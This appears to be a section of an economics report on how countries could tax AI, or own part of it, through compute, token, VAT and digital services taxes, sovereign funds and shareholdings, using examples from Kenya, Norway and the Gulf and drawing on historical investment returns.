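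### Arguments over jobs and moving abroad

The economist Brian Albrecht opposes any tax on compute. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) points out that drug companies, weather forecasters and banks all use computing, so the tax would raise the cost of everything they make. He doubts that owners of capital would bear the tax for long, because they would invest less, which would lower wages. He adds that the government might have reason to subsidise compute if one company's work on chips and models helps others build better ones, though he doesn't think anyone knows enough to set the subsidy.

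He also doubts that lawmakers could define taxable compute without either missing most AI or taxing every phone. In an article for The American Prospect, Casar notes that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Those counts would help tax the services they sell, but not a bank that runs a free model on its own chips. Casar's bill would tax the bank only if the model reduced its workforce costs. A tax inspector would find that much harder to establish than the amount on an invoice.

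The case for taxing AI because it replaces workers depends on harms that companies don't pay for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Falk and Tsoukalas on one such harm. A company that lays off workers saves their wages, but those workers then spend less at other businesses. A tax could make the company take that loss into account. Albrecht distrusts arguments of this kind because people can claim hidden benefits or harms for almost anything. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, complain that lawmakers have been choosing among taxes without first deciding what the taxes should achieve.

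The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another US think tank, thinks there is no problem for the tax to solve. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* says at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. ITIF also calculates that labour's share of US income, about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, because economic growth makes up for smaller declines. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

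That record is weak evidence about transformative AI, but even a much faster fall in labour's share might not reach ITIF's threshold. In Benzell and colleagues' transformative scenario, labour's share of US income falls by about 0.8 points a year to 2050 while output grows by 4.7% a year, so total American wages, and the taxes on them, would still rise. Other countries can't count on the same rise. When the Kenyan firm replaces its bookkeepers with a foreign model, Kenya loses the tax on their wages, and most of the growth that would make up for it happens in the United States.

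ITIF, the Tax Foundation and Albrecht all warn that American taxes would push data centres abroad. ITIF notes that companies are already looking at Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Those countries might welcome the business, but much of the profit would go to foreign owners, as with the data centre in the first section. Wyden's staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. They suggest that non-tax obstacles and the American lead in advanced data centres may limit how many companies could leave.

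### Taxing tokens where people use them

*Source taxation* taxes income or sales where production takes place, and *destination taxation* taxes them where the customer is. The American electricity taxes and Wyden's excise fall on production, so a country that only buys AI can't copy them. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax at the destination, so the revenue would go to the customer's country wherever the model runs.

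In their example, an AI company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final use, so an AI service that one business sells to another would be exempt. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold, to protect small local firms.

A government would need to check how many tokens each company had sold. This is difficult because the same sentence can break into different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language. Irwin and colleagues consider a company that exploits this by splitting text one way for the customer's bill and another way for the tax return. It might also secretly use a cheaper model than the one it reports, or hide the tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. They propose three levels of checking:

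1. **Outside records.** The cloud company that runs the model logs the tokens and reports them to the tax authority, which compares them with the AI company's figures.
2. **Standard rates.** If the logs don't settle the matter, the authority charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. If the average is 1,000 per request and the company handled 2 million requests, it owes tax on 2 billion tokens, whatever it reports. Norway uses a similar method to tax oil.
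3. **Full inspection.** As a last resort, the company must show auditors how the model produced its output.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to do the first two, so a token tax today would require full inspections, which companies would resist to protect their secrets. Customers could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips in an international registry and building verification into the hardware, but neither exists at the scale needed.

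These checks would be much easier for the United States than for Kenya. Kenya's tax authority can't order Amazon to hand over the logs of a data centre in Virginia, so it would need help from the American government or from Amazon. Kenya could threaten to block a company that didn't pay, but carrying out the threat would cut Kenyans off from its AI.

A token tax may not require counting tokens, since a tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill can be calculated from the bill alone. Albrecht similarly argues that Korinek and Lockwood's version, with business use exempt, is really an ordinary sales tax on AI. Token counts would matter mainly for AI that has no separate price, such as a free chatbot or a model that a company runs for itself. A token tax also would not shrink, as a tax on calculations would, if a developer halved the computing needed for the same output. However, a tax set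 as a percentage of the bill would shrink if the price fell.

The exemption for business use also conflicts with the purpose of the tax. Irwin and colleagues want to stop tax systems from favouring machines over workers, but the token tax would exempt the AI that companies buy to replace workers. The Kenyan firm that replaced its bookkeepers would owe nothing. Taxing business use would protect some jobs but cause the waste that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid.

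For now, a token tax would raise modest sums. If India's share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 matched its 5.8% share of Claude use, a 10% tax would bring in about $390 million a year, or 27 cents per Indian. This estimate is high, since Indians probably pay less than their share of use suggests and much of the revenue comes from businesses. Other AI companies would pay too, but token taxes would matter to a national budget only if AI revenue became many times larger.

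### One sale from Virginia to Nairobi

Suppose a student in Nairobi pays $100 a year for an American AI service. The AI company pays $60 of that to a cloud company with a data centre in Virginia. The table shows what each tax would raise from this sale, and from the same sale to a business, if prices stayed the same. It uses Michel's 3% rate for the American excise and Irwin and colleagues' 10% rate for the token tax.

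| Tax | Government that collects | Sale to a student | Sale to a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excise on data centre receipts, 3% | United States | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Value-added tax, 16% | Kenya | $16 | $0 |
| Tax on foreign digital sellers, 3% | Kenya | $3 | $3 |
| Token tax on final use, 10% | Kenya | $10 | $0 |

*Value-added tax* (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses can usually reclaim on their purchases, so only the final customer bears it. Kenya, like many countries, requires foreign companies to collect VAT on digital services they sell to Kenyans. This VAT already brings Kenya more from the student's purchase than a 10% token tax would.

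A *digital services tax* takes a percentage of a foreign or large company's revenue from local users. Kenya introduced one at 1.5% in 2021. In December 2024, it switched to a tax that treats 10% of a foreign digital seller's Kenyan sales as profit and takes 30% of that, or 3% of sales. Businesses can't deduct the tax, so it also collects from the firm that replaced its bookkeepers. The seller owes it even after making a loss, which is the weakness Michel found in Wyden's excise.

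European digital services taxes would mostly not apply to subscriptions to AI models. Britain's tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and France's covers online marketplaces and targeted advertising. An AI subscription doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

### If the seller passes the tax on

Kenya may gain less than its government collects, because Kenyans may pay the tax through higher prices. This table shows how much better or worse off Kenya as a whole would be after the student's purchase, counting the government's revenue and any rise in the price. It leaves out customers who stop buying.

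| Tax | Seller absorbs it | Seller passes on half | Seller passes on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| US excise | $0 | −$0.90 | −$1.80 |
| Kenyan VAT | +$16 | +$8 | $0 |
| Kenyan tax on digital sellers | +$3 | +$1.50 | $0 |
| Token tax | +$10 | +$5 | $0 |

If the AI company passes all of a Kenyan tax on to its Kenyan customers, the money only moves from them to the Kenyan government, and Kenya gets no share of the company's income. The tax may still be useful, because the government can spend the money on people who lost their jobs. If the company passes on the American excise, Kenyans pay $1.80 to the US Treasury.

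How much of a tax a seller passes on depends on how much profit it can give up. In the earlier example of the Peruvian insurer, AI could process a claim for $1 of computing. Suppose Peru taxed the AI company at 10% of the price, without exempting business use.

- With several equally good sellers, the price is $1.10, and each seller earns only 10 cents. The sellers have to raise the price to about $1.22 to cover the tax, so Peruvians pay all of it.
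- With one leading seller and a weaker free model, the price is $2.90, and the insurer will switch if it goes above $3. The seller can add only 10 cents. Peru collects 30 cents and is 20 cents better off.
- With a single seller, the price is $9.50, and the insurer's clerks would do the work for $10. The seller can add 50 cents. Peru collects $1 and is 50 cents better off.

A tax at the destination therefore captures foreign profit best where competition is weak, which is also where Peru gains least from cheap AI. In the example with a free model, the American company has to absorb most of the tax because the insurer can avoid it by running the free model itself. If Peru closed this loophole, as Irwin and colleagues would like, the free model would cost more too, and the American company could pass on more of the tax. If Peru left it open, some firms would choose a worse model just to avoid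 the tax.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could drive out users who can barely afford AI. They want economists to simulate the effects before governments choose a rate, and they suggest delaying the tax until AI profits are very large. The delay would protect early users, but by then the companies would have more money and influence to oppose the tax.

### Taxing profit without an office

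VAT and token taxes fall on sales. An AI company's profit is harder for the customer's country to tax, because most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there, usually a fixed place of business such as an office or a factory. Under OECD guidance, a server that a company owns or leases can count if the company operates it there, but a website can't, and renting space on someone else's servers usually doesn't. If Anthropic rented computing from a data centre in Nairobi, the data centre's owner would probably owe Kenyan tax on its profits, but Anthropic might owe none.

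Kenya has no income tax treaty with the United States, so its own laws determine whether it can tax an American company that sells to Kenyans directly from the United States. Countries with such treaties designed their digital services taxes to fall on revenue, partly to avoid the treaties' limits on taxing profit. The United States regards these taxes as unfair because they fall mainly on large American companies.

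In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a replacement in talks led by the OECD. The agreement has two parts, called pillars. *Pillar One* would apply to companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where their customers are could tax a quarter of the profit beyond that margin, divided among them in proportion to sales. Those countries would give up their digital services taxes.

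For example, an AI company might have revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion. Customers' countries could tax a quarter of the $20 billion of profit above the 10% margin, or $5 billion. If Kenya accounted for 0.2% of the company's sales, it could tax $10 million of profit, which at 30% would bring in $3 million. Its existing 3% tax would raise $6 million from the same $200 million of sales. Kenya was one of four countries that declined to join the 2021 agreement. A loss-making company such as Anthropic would owe nothing under Pillar One.

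Pillar One has never taken effect. The treaty to implement it cannot enter into force without the United States, because it must be ratified by countries that are home to most of the companies it covers. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD agreement had no force in the United States.

*Pillar Two* sets a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinational companies with revenue of at least €750 million. Many countries have applied it since 2024. If a company records its profits in a country that taxes them at 5%, that country can collect the missing 10%, and if it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. In January 2026, the countries in the OECD talks agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let those other countries collect. Pillar Two may discourage an AI company from moving profits to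 a tax haven, but it was never meant to give tax revenue to the countries where the company's customers are. For example, it gives Kenya no right to tax profits that the company records in California.

### A UN convention and American retaliation

Many developing countries thought the OECD talks served rich countries and wanted the United Nations to set the rules instead. In 2024, the General Assembly voted to begin negotiating a tax convention, with nine countries opposed, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The terms call for a fair division of the right to tax multinational companies. Negotiators are also working on a separate agreement about taxing services sold across borders, which would directly affect AI. They are due to submit their texts in 2027.

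The United States walked out of the talks on a UN tax convention in February 2025. The convention would bind only the countries that joined it, so it couldn't compel the American government to accept a tax on American AI companies. It could still help Kenya and its neighbours agree on similar taxes, which would make it harder for companies to play them against each other. The UN's model tax treaty already includes an optional article that lets the customer's country tax payments for automated digital services, with a suggested rate of 3% or 4%, but few countries have put it in their treaties.

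American retaliation may be a bigger obstacle than treaties. Irwin and colleagues list it among the main objections to their proposal and cite earlier US threats to impose tariffs over digital services taxes. Such threats have since had some success. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, the night before the first payments were due. India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising the same year, while trying to negotiate a trade deal. Britain kept its tax despite American pressure.

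In August 2025, Trump also threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes, which is especially serious for an outside country that hopes to build data centres. Even ordinary tariffs could cost far more than an AI tax would raise. Kenya sells the United States roughly $700 million of goods a year, so an extra 10% tariff would be about $70 million, compared with the $6 million from the AI company in the example above. American buyers would pay some of the tariff, but Kenyan clothing factories could lose orders.

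Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries impose token taxes together, so that the United States would have to retaliate against all of them. They point to the EU, which introduced strict laws on privacy and AI despite American opposition. Tax is harder because EU tax laws generally need the consent of every member, and the members failed to agree on a common digital services tax in 2019.

VAT is less likely to provoke retaliation, because local companies have to charge it too. The Trump administration has still included foreign VAT in its complaints about unfair trade, but nearly every country outside the United States charges it, and punishing them all would be much harder than punishing Canada for a single tax.

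## Foreign savers and sovereign funds as owners of AI companies today

A country that can't tax American AI profits may still have residents who receive some of them as shareholders. Foreigners already own a large part of corporate America. Liberty Street Economics' *Honey, Who Shrunk the U.S. Income Surplus?* (2026), from a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives these totals for the end of 2025, in trillions of dollars:

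| Type of asset | Foreigners own in the US | Americans own abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio equity | 22.3 | 15.1 |
| Direct investment | 20.3 | 13.9 |
| Bonds, loans and deposits | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Gold reserves | n/a | 1.1 |
| Total | 68.5 | 41.0 |

Among foreign holdings of US assets, portfolio equity matters most for AI. Bonds pay the same interest whether or not AI succeeds, and foreign direct investment in the United States is concentrated in chemicals, trade and finance, according to *The United States and Its Creditors* (Chari and Milesi Ferretti, 2026). In June 2026, US statisticians began correcting their assumption that foreign-owned businesses in the country gained value as fast as the American stock market, which technology companies had pushed up. Foreign claims on the United States had exceeded American claims abroad by about 90% of US GDP, a gap the Brookings paper now puts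 at about 71%. A German company with a chemical plant in Texas has probably gained much less from the AI boom than a German saver with Nvidia shares.

Foreigners own less than a fifth of US shares, according to Federal Reserve data cited by Chari and Milesi Ferretti. Their holdings, worth $22.3 trillion, cover every industry. The seven biggest technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value at the end of 2025, so if foreigners held the market in proportion, they had roughly $7 trillion in those companies. This is a generous estimate of their stake in AI, since the seven include Apple and Tesla.

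### Gains on paper

If foreigners own 18% of Nvidia and its value rises by $100 billion, they gain $18 billion and Americans gain $82 billion. The US net international investment position falls by $18 billion even though Americans have become richer.

From the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, foreigners bought just over $11 trillion of American assets, and rising prices added another $16 trillion to the value of their holdings. The June correction would reduce the second figure to roughly $10 trillion. Most of the gain came from shares, although foreigners put most of their new money into other assets. Chari and Milesi-Ferretti calculate that between 2020 and 2025 foreigners bought US bonds worth 3% of US GDP a year and shares worth 1.1%. They bought hardly any shares on balance in the 2010s, so the boom largely benefited people who had already owned shares for years.

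Little of this has reached foreigners as income. Large US companies pay annual dividends of just over 1% of their share price. In 2025, Americans received about as much investment income from abroad as they paid to foreigners, although foreigners owned $27.5 trillion more in US assets than Americans owned abroad, according to figures published at the time.

Foreigners would also share in a crash. If US shares fell by 30%, foreign holders would lose about $6.7 trillion.

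### Shares in rich countries, bonds in most others

Chari and Milesi-Ferretti find that most emerging economies, including China, mainly hold American bonds. Investors in the euro area, Britain, Canada and Australia hold far more shares. Pension funds, insurers and investment funds do most of the investing in those countries, and their rules allow or encourage them to buy shares. In emerging economies, the main investor is usually the central bank, which needs reserves that it can sell quickly in a crisis. India, for example, increased its holdings of US government bonds more than fivefold between 2011 and 2024.

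These bonds offer no insurance against AI, and an AI boom could reduce their value by raising interest rates, as it does in Benzell and colleagues' model. If rates rose from 3% to 7%, a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 and a 3% coupon would fall to about $72. Central banks mostly hold bonds that mature sooner, which lose less. A two-year bond would fall to about $93, and its owner could soon reinvest at the higher rate.

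Financial centres make it hard to tell who owns what. If a teacher in Chile buys into an Irish fund that holds Nvidia shares, US statistics record an Irish owner. Funds in the Cayman Islands appear to be among the largest foreign investors in the United States, but most of their American holdings ultimately belong to Americans. Japanese investors had more than $650 billion in Cayman funds in 2023. China keeps some of its reserves with Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for clients, so Belgium appears to own bonds that belong to China.

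Chari and Milesi-Ferretti trace many of these holdings to their owners, but they can't identify investors from outside the euro area who use Irish and Luxembourg funds. The total value of holdings with no known owner is large and has grown since 2017. Some of these holdings may belong to wealthy people in poor countries, who would then have a larger stake in AI than national figures suggest.

### US shares per person

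Foreigners' $22.3 trillion in American shares averages about $2,800 for each of the roughly 7.9 billion people outside the United States. Americans own at least $89 trillion of these shares, or about $260,000 each. Holdings are very unequal within both groups, but the ninetyfold gap between the averages gives an idea of how unevenly a rise in American share prices benefits people inside and outside the country.

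The differences among outside countries are even larger:

| Country | Rough value of US shares | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (state fund only) | $730 billion | $130,000 |
| Canada | At least $1 trillion | At least $24,000 |
| India (mutual funds only) | At most $7 billion | At most $5 |

The Norwegian estimate assumes that the state fund keeps about 70% of its money in shares and about half of that in the United States. The Indian estimate is the regulatory limit, as of 2025, on how much all the country's mutual funds together could invest in foreign securities. It leaves out later gains in value and shares that richer Indians buy directly. If American shares rose by half, the average Norwegian would gain $65,000 through the fund, the average Canadian at least $12,000, and the average Indian about $2.50 through mutual funds.

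### Home bias

India is an extreme case of *home bias*, the tendency of investors to hold more of their own country's assets than its share of the world market would suggest. Economists often measure it like this:

Home bias = 1 − (foreign share of the investor's portfolio ÷ foreign share of the world market)

A score of 0 means the investor holds foreign shares in proportion to their share of the world market, and a score of 1 means it holds none. If Canada makes up 3% of the world market and a Canadian pension fund has 70% of its stock portfolio in foreign shares, its score is 1 − 0.70/0.97, or about 0.28. A Kenyan fund with 2% in foreign shares would score about 0.98.

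Some of this caution is reasonable. Pensioners spend their local currency, and investors know more about companies at home. Governments also limit foreign investment. Kenya lets pension funds put up to 15% of their money abroad, though the funds have used only a small part of that allowance. When a country short of capital buys foreign AI shares, it gives up some investment at home. A Kenyan fund that moved a tenth of its money into American shares would have less to lend to the government and local firms, so borrowing in Kenya would probably become more expensive.

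A simple calculation shows roughly how much home bias reduces foreign ownership of American companies. Suppose the world's shares are worth 100 and American companies make up 60 of that, close to their weight in common global indexes. If foreigners own 18% of the American companies, they hold 10.8. Americans hold about two-thirds as much abroad, or 7.3. Foreigners' total holdings are then 40 − 7.3 + 10.8, or 43.5. If everyone held the same worldwide mix, foreigners would own 43.5% of every company, including the American ones. Their share of AI profits would more than double without any transfer of wealth to them, though they would hold less of their own countries' companies.

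### Stakes in private AI companies

A few sovereign funds invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI while all three were still private. According to IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026), the largest AI funding rounds since 2024 have all included sovereign money, nearly all of it from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore.

Abu Dhabi has the broadest set of stakes. Its investment company MGX, which the Emirati AI firm G42 and the state fund Mubadala set up in 2024, owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The UAE's national security adviser chairs MGX. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX co-led an Anthropic round in February 2026 and aims to manage more than $100 billion.

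The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. It joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, as did GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Saudi Arabia invested through HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company that put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares when Elon Musk merged xAI with SpaceX.

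The amounts these funds have invested are easy to overstate. MGX probably spent much less than the $41.5 billion of "identifiable commitments" that IE University attributes to it over 18 months. The university's ranking by deal value shows almost the same figure, and that ranking usually counts the whole of a funding round even if a fund provided only part of it. Even the full $41.5 billion would be a small fraction of the roughly $7 trillion that foreigners hold in the big listed technology companies.

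Sovereign funds also tend to invest late in a company's growth. They took part in 1,171 venture deals between 2020 and 2025, of which only 3% were investments in companies that had not yet reached a $1 billion valuation but later did. They have invested in 62% of private companies worth more than $50 billion, but only 7% of those worth $1–2 billion.

Investors who buy late can still earn high returns. Anthropic's September 2025 round valued the company at $183 billion, and shares from that round were worth about six times as much at the November 2026 offer price, after accounting for new shares issued since. Earlier bets went worse for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, which put large sums into SoftBank's first Vision Fund. That fund backed WeWork, an office-rental company that later filed for bankruptcy.

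A private AI company can refuse to sell shares to a fund, however much money the fund has. Anthropic at first refused investment from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds, then changed its mind. If a company is listed, a fund can usually buy its shares from existing owners instead.

### Where the listings stand

Two of the three companies have now sold shares to the public.

| Company | Position in early December 2026 | How an outside saver can own part of it |
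|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed in June | Buy its shares |
| Anthropic | Listed on November 19 | Buy its shares, or those of Amazon or Google's parent, Alphabet |
| OpenAI | Still private | Buy shares in its investors, such as Microsoft or SoftBank |

SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic's offer broke that record with $81.3 billion, then grew to $93.5 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced after the sale closed. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company had set aside up to 20% of the offer for small investors, who ended up with about 15%.

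OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but Sam Altman said in September that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In early December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still described a listing as only a possibility and reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

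Some investors got better terms than the public even in Anthropic's listing. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the offer price of $83, while the first buyers on the stock exchange paid about a third more. Six of the seven are American, and the other is an investment arm of TSMC. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so some of their investment may come back to them as orders.

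Anthropic's largest corporate owners are American too. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion, or 28% of the $1.1 trillion value of the shares that existed when trading began. The usual $1.5 trillion valuation presumably also counts shares that employees and lenders can still claim. Amazon can also convert some of its loans to Anthropic into shares under certain conditions. If it converted all of those loans, its stake would rise to 23.6% and every other owner's percentage would fall by about a tenth.

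Savers abroad therefore owned part of Anthropic long before it listed, often without knowing it. If foreigners own 18% of Amazon and Alphabet, they own about 5% of Anthropic through these two companies, a stake worth some $55 billion at the offer price. They also benefit from what Anthropic pays its backers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with Amazon and Google by 2036, and cloud companies keep a fee on the 44% of its sales that go through their marketplaces.

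### Norway's cheaper route

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the world's largest sovereign fund, with $2.1 trillion in March 2026. It invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad, almost entirely in listed shares, bonds and property. The Norwegian government has repeatedly refused to let it invest in private companies generally, so it couldn't join AI companies' private funding rounds as QIA and GIC did.

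Instead, the fund owns an average of about 1.5% of every listed company in the world. In mid-2025 it held around 1.3% of both Nvidia and Microsoft, each stake worth about $50 billion. If it owns just over 1% of Amazon and Alphabet, its indirect stake in Anthropic through them was worth nearly $4 billion at the offer price. The fund missed the steepest rise in the private companies' value, but it didn't have to guess which of them would succeed or negotiate with anyone for its shares.

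Foreign funds don't get much control over AI companies, whether they buy listed shares or invest privately. Norway's fund publishes how it votes its shares, but it can't own more than 10% of a company's voting stock. Large investors in private companies don't always get votes. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. A Gulf or Singaporean fund with a much smaller stake is unlikely to have more say over how Anthropic develops AI, although it may have better access to the company's managers than an ordinary shareholder.

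### Wealth per person

IE University counts 109 sovereign funds with combined assets of $15.1 trillion. How much these funds could do for a country's residents depends heavily on its population.

| Fund | Assets | Population | Assets per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | $2.1 trillion | 5.6 million | $375,000 |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | $1.19 trillion | 11 million (whole UAE) | $108,000 |
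| Korea Investment Corporation | $232 billion | 52 million | $4,500 |
| China Investment Corporation | $1.57 trillion | 1.4 billion | $1,100 |
| Indonesia's Danantara | $230 billion | 285 million | $800 |
| All African funds together | Under $151 billion | 1.5 billion | Under $100 |

Only about a tenth of the people in the United Arab Emirates are citizens, so the Abu Dhabi fund holds over $1 million per citizen. At the other end of the table, the totals overstate any stake in foreign AI, because Danantara mainly owns Indonesian state companies and the China Investment Corporation holds large stakes in Chinese state banks.

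India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, with a combined population of about 1.9 billion, have no fund that invests national savings in foreign shares. India's National Investment and Infrastructure Fund invests in India. Kenya's cabinet approved a sovereign fund in December 2025, and Tanzania is planning one, but approving a fund doesn't finance it. Norway and Abu Dhabi had oil revenue they didn't need to spend at once, and Singapore had decades of budget surpluses. A government that runs a deficit would have to borrow to buy AI shares.

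### Data centres as part of the deal

Gulf governments want their AI investments to bring domestic growth as well as financial returns. Hancock reports that the Emirates aim for AI to contribute 40% of GDP by 2031, and Saudi Arabia 12% by the end of the decade. Dividends don't count towards GDP, so both countries also need AI businesses at home to meet these targets.

The main Emirati project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi, inside a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. G42 is building the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for around $30 billion. The first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, and the developers expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. G42 also helped found MGX, which owns part of OpenAI, so the same Emirati group is both OpenAI's investor and its data centre partner.

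To the extent that G42 owns the Abu Dhabi campus, the campus's profit belongs to an Emirati company and counts in the country's GNI as well as its GDP. The Emirates still have to pay American firms for the chips, and the project will succeed only if enough customers rent them.

Saudi Arabia has focused even more on building at home. Eleven of the 20 deals the Public Investment Fund made between July 2024 and December 2025 were for Saudi projects or joint ventures. HUMAIN has agreed partnerships worth about $10 billion each with Google Cloud and the chip designer AMD.

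Most of the sovereign money still went abroad, much of it to the United States, the country already furthest ahead in AI. American companies and projects accounted for 55% of the value of sovereign funds' direct deals in those 18 months, up from 31% in the 18 months before. This looks like the movement of capital towards leading countries that Benzell and colleagues predict, though a quarter of the American total came from the $55 billion purchase of Electronic Arts, a video game company. If AI concentrates production in the United States, the Gulf states will have helped finance that production and will own part of it.

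### Chinese AI companies and Asian chip makers

Foreigners can also invest in China's AI industry, though many of its leading developers have stayed private. They have for years been able to buy shares in Alibaba and Tencent through listings in New York and Hong Kong. Prosus, a Dutch-listed company controlled by South Africa's Naspers, owns a little under a quarter of Tencent, so South African pension savers have an unusually direct claim on a Chinese AI developer. Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund, which paid for its early models without outside investors. Outside savers can't buy shares in DeepSeek, though anyone can download its models for free. Moonshot raised its money privately from backers including Alibaba.

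Foreigners own a much larger share of the Asian companies that make AI chips than of the American stock market. They hold more than 70% of TSMC and around half of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, but less than a fifth of American stocks. Many of these foreign owners are American and European funds, so a large part of the profit from making chips in Taiwan and South Korea goes to the United States and Europe.

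If TSMC pays $100 in dividends and foreigners own 70% of it, $70 goes to them and $30 to shareholders in Taiwan. Taiwan normally withholds 21% of dividends paid abroad, so its government collects about $15 of the $70. Residents and the government together keep about $45 of the $100, on top of TSMC's wages and the tax on its profits. Taiwanese investors have put much of their foreign savings into American bonds, which will pay the same interest however much TSMC earns from AI.

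## What foreign owners earned from earlier booms

Foreigners who owned American shares before the AI boom have gained trillions of dollars, mostly on paper. Earlier booms give a better idea of what foreign owners can expect over several decades and who in their countries benefits.

### British savings in foreign railways

*British Investment Overseas 1870-1913* (Goetzmann and Ukhov, 2005) reports that British investors sent 4–8% of national output abroad each year between 1871 and 1913, a much higher proportion than in other rich countries. By 1913, foreign assets made up about a third of Britain's net wealth, up from 7% in 1850. They were worth roughly £4 billion, when Britain's GDP was about £2.5 billion. At a return of 5%, they would have added £200 million a year, or 8% of GDP, to British residents' income.

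About 40% of the money was in railways. A fifth of it was in the United States and another fifth in Latin America. British investors took 62.5% of a loan the Argentine North-Eastern Railway raised in 1888 and owned 65% of the shares in the Canadian Pacific. When the Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway issued $88 million of bonds in 1896, it allocated 29.5% of them to London.

On average, these investments paid better than British ones. The economist Michael Edelstein calculated returns on 566 shares and bonds between 1870 and 1913 and found that, after adjusting for risk, foreign shares earned 1.58% a year more than domestic ones. Over 43 years, that difference would leave an investor with nearly twice as much money. But some investors lost heavily, including people who lent in the 1820s to new South American states, all of which except Brazil soon defaulted.

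Historians disagree about whether Britain as a whole gained from investing abroad. William Kennedy estimated that investing that money at home would have raised national income by 25–50%, since British industry would have had more machinery. Goetzmann and Ukhov defend the investors, calculating that a sensible mix of shares would have been about 38% foreign, close to the roughly 34% that Britons held. Even if foreign assets had earned no more than similar British ones, some would still have been worth buying to spread risk. Both sides could be right, because investors receive only the return on a factory, while the country where it is built also gets the wages and taxes.

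A Canadian pension fund that buys American AI shares today is doing much the same as a London investor who bought Argentine railway shares. Kenya is in a weaker position than either investor. Britain had savings to spare, and nearly half of the money it invested abroad went to its empire, so British law protected many of the investments. Railway builders in Argentina also needed foreign capital, whereas American AI companies can raise most of theirs at home. British investors also held many bonds rather than shares. The British record is therefore good evidence that foreign investment can be profitable, but weaker evidence that it gives the owner a share of a boom.

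### Why growth often fails to reach shareholders

*Economic growth and equity returns* (Ritter, 2005) compares economic growth with share returns in 16 countries since 1900. The figures for six of them are yearly averages after inflation, ending in 2000 for dividends and in 2002 for the rest.

| Country | Growth in GDP per head | Growth in dividends per share | Return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
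| Japan | 2.9% | −3.3% | 4.1% |
| Italy | 2.3% | −2.0% | 2.1% |
| Sweden | 2.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| United States | 1.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Australia | 1.6% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| South Africa | 0.9% | 1.5% | 6.7% |

Of the 16 countries, Japan's economy grew fastest, but its shareholders earned less than those in South Africa, whose economy grew slowest. Across all 16, the correlation between growth and returns was −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.31 for 21 developed countries between 1900 and 2019, and 0.19 for 15 emerging markets since 1988. With so few countries, all three results could be due to chance. They show that a country's growth rate has been a poor guide to its shareholders' returns, but not that growth hurts shareholders.

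New shares are one reason existing shareholders' earnings can grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a profit of $100, or $1 a share. It sells another 100 shares at a fair price and builds a second factory that also earns $100. Its profit doubles, but each share still earns $1 because the new shareholders own half the profit. The same happens when the growth comes from new companies. In the United States between 1871 and 2001, GDP grew by 3.9% a year after inflation, while dividends per share grew by 1.1%. Someone who buys shares in today's AI companies won't automatically own part of any company that overtakes them.

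Investors also tend to pay more for shares when they expect fast growth. If the ratio of share prices to dividends stays the same, the yearly return on a share is roughly:

Return = dividend ÷ share price + growth in dividends per share

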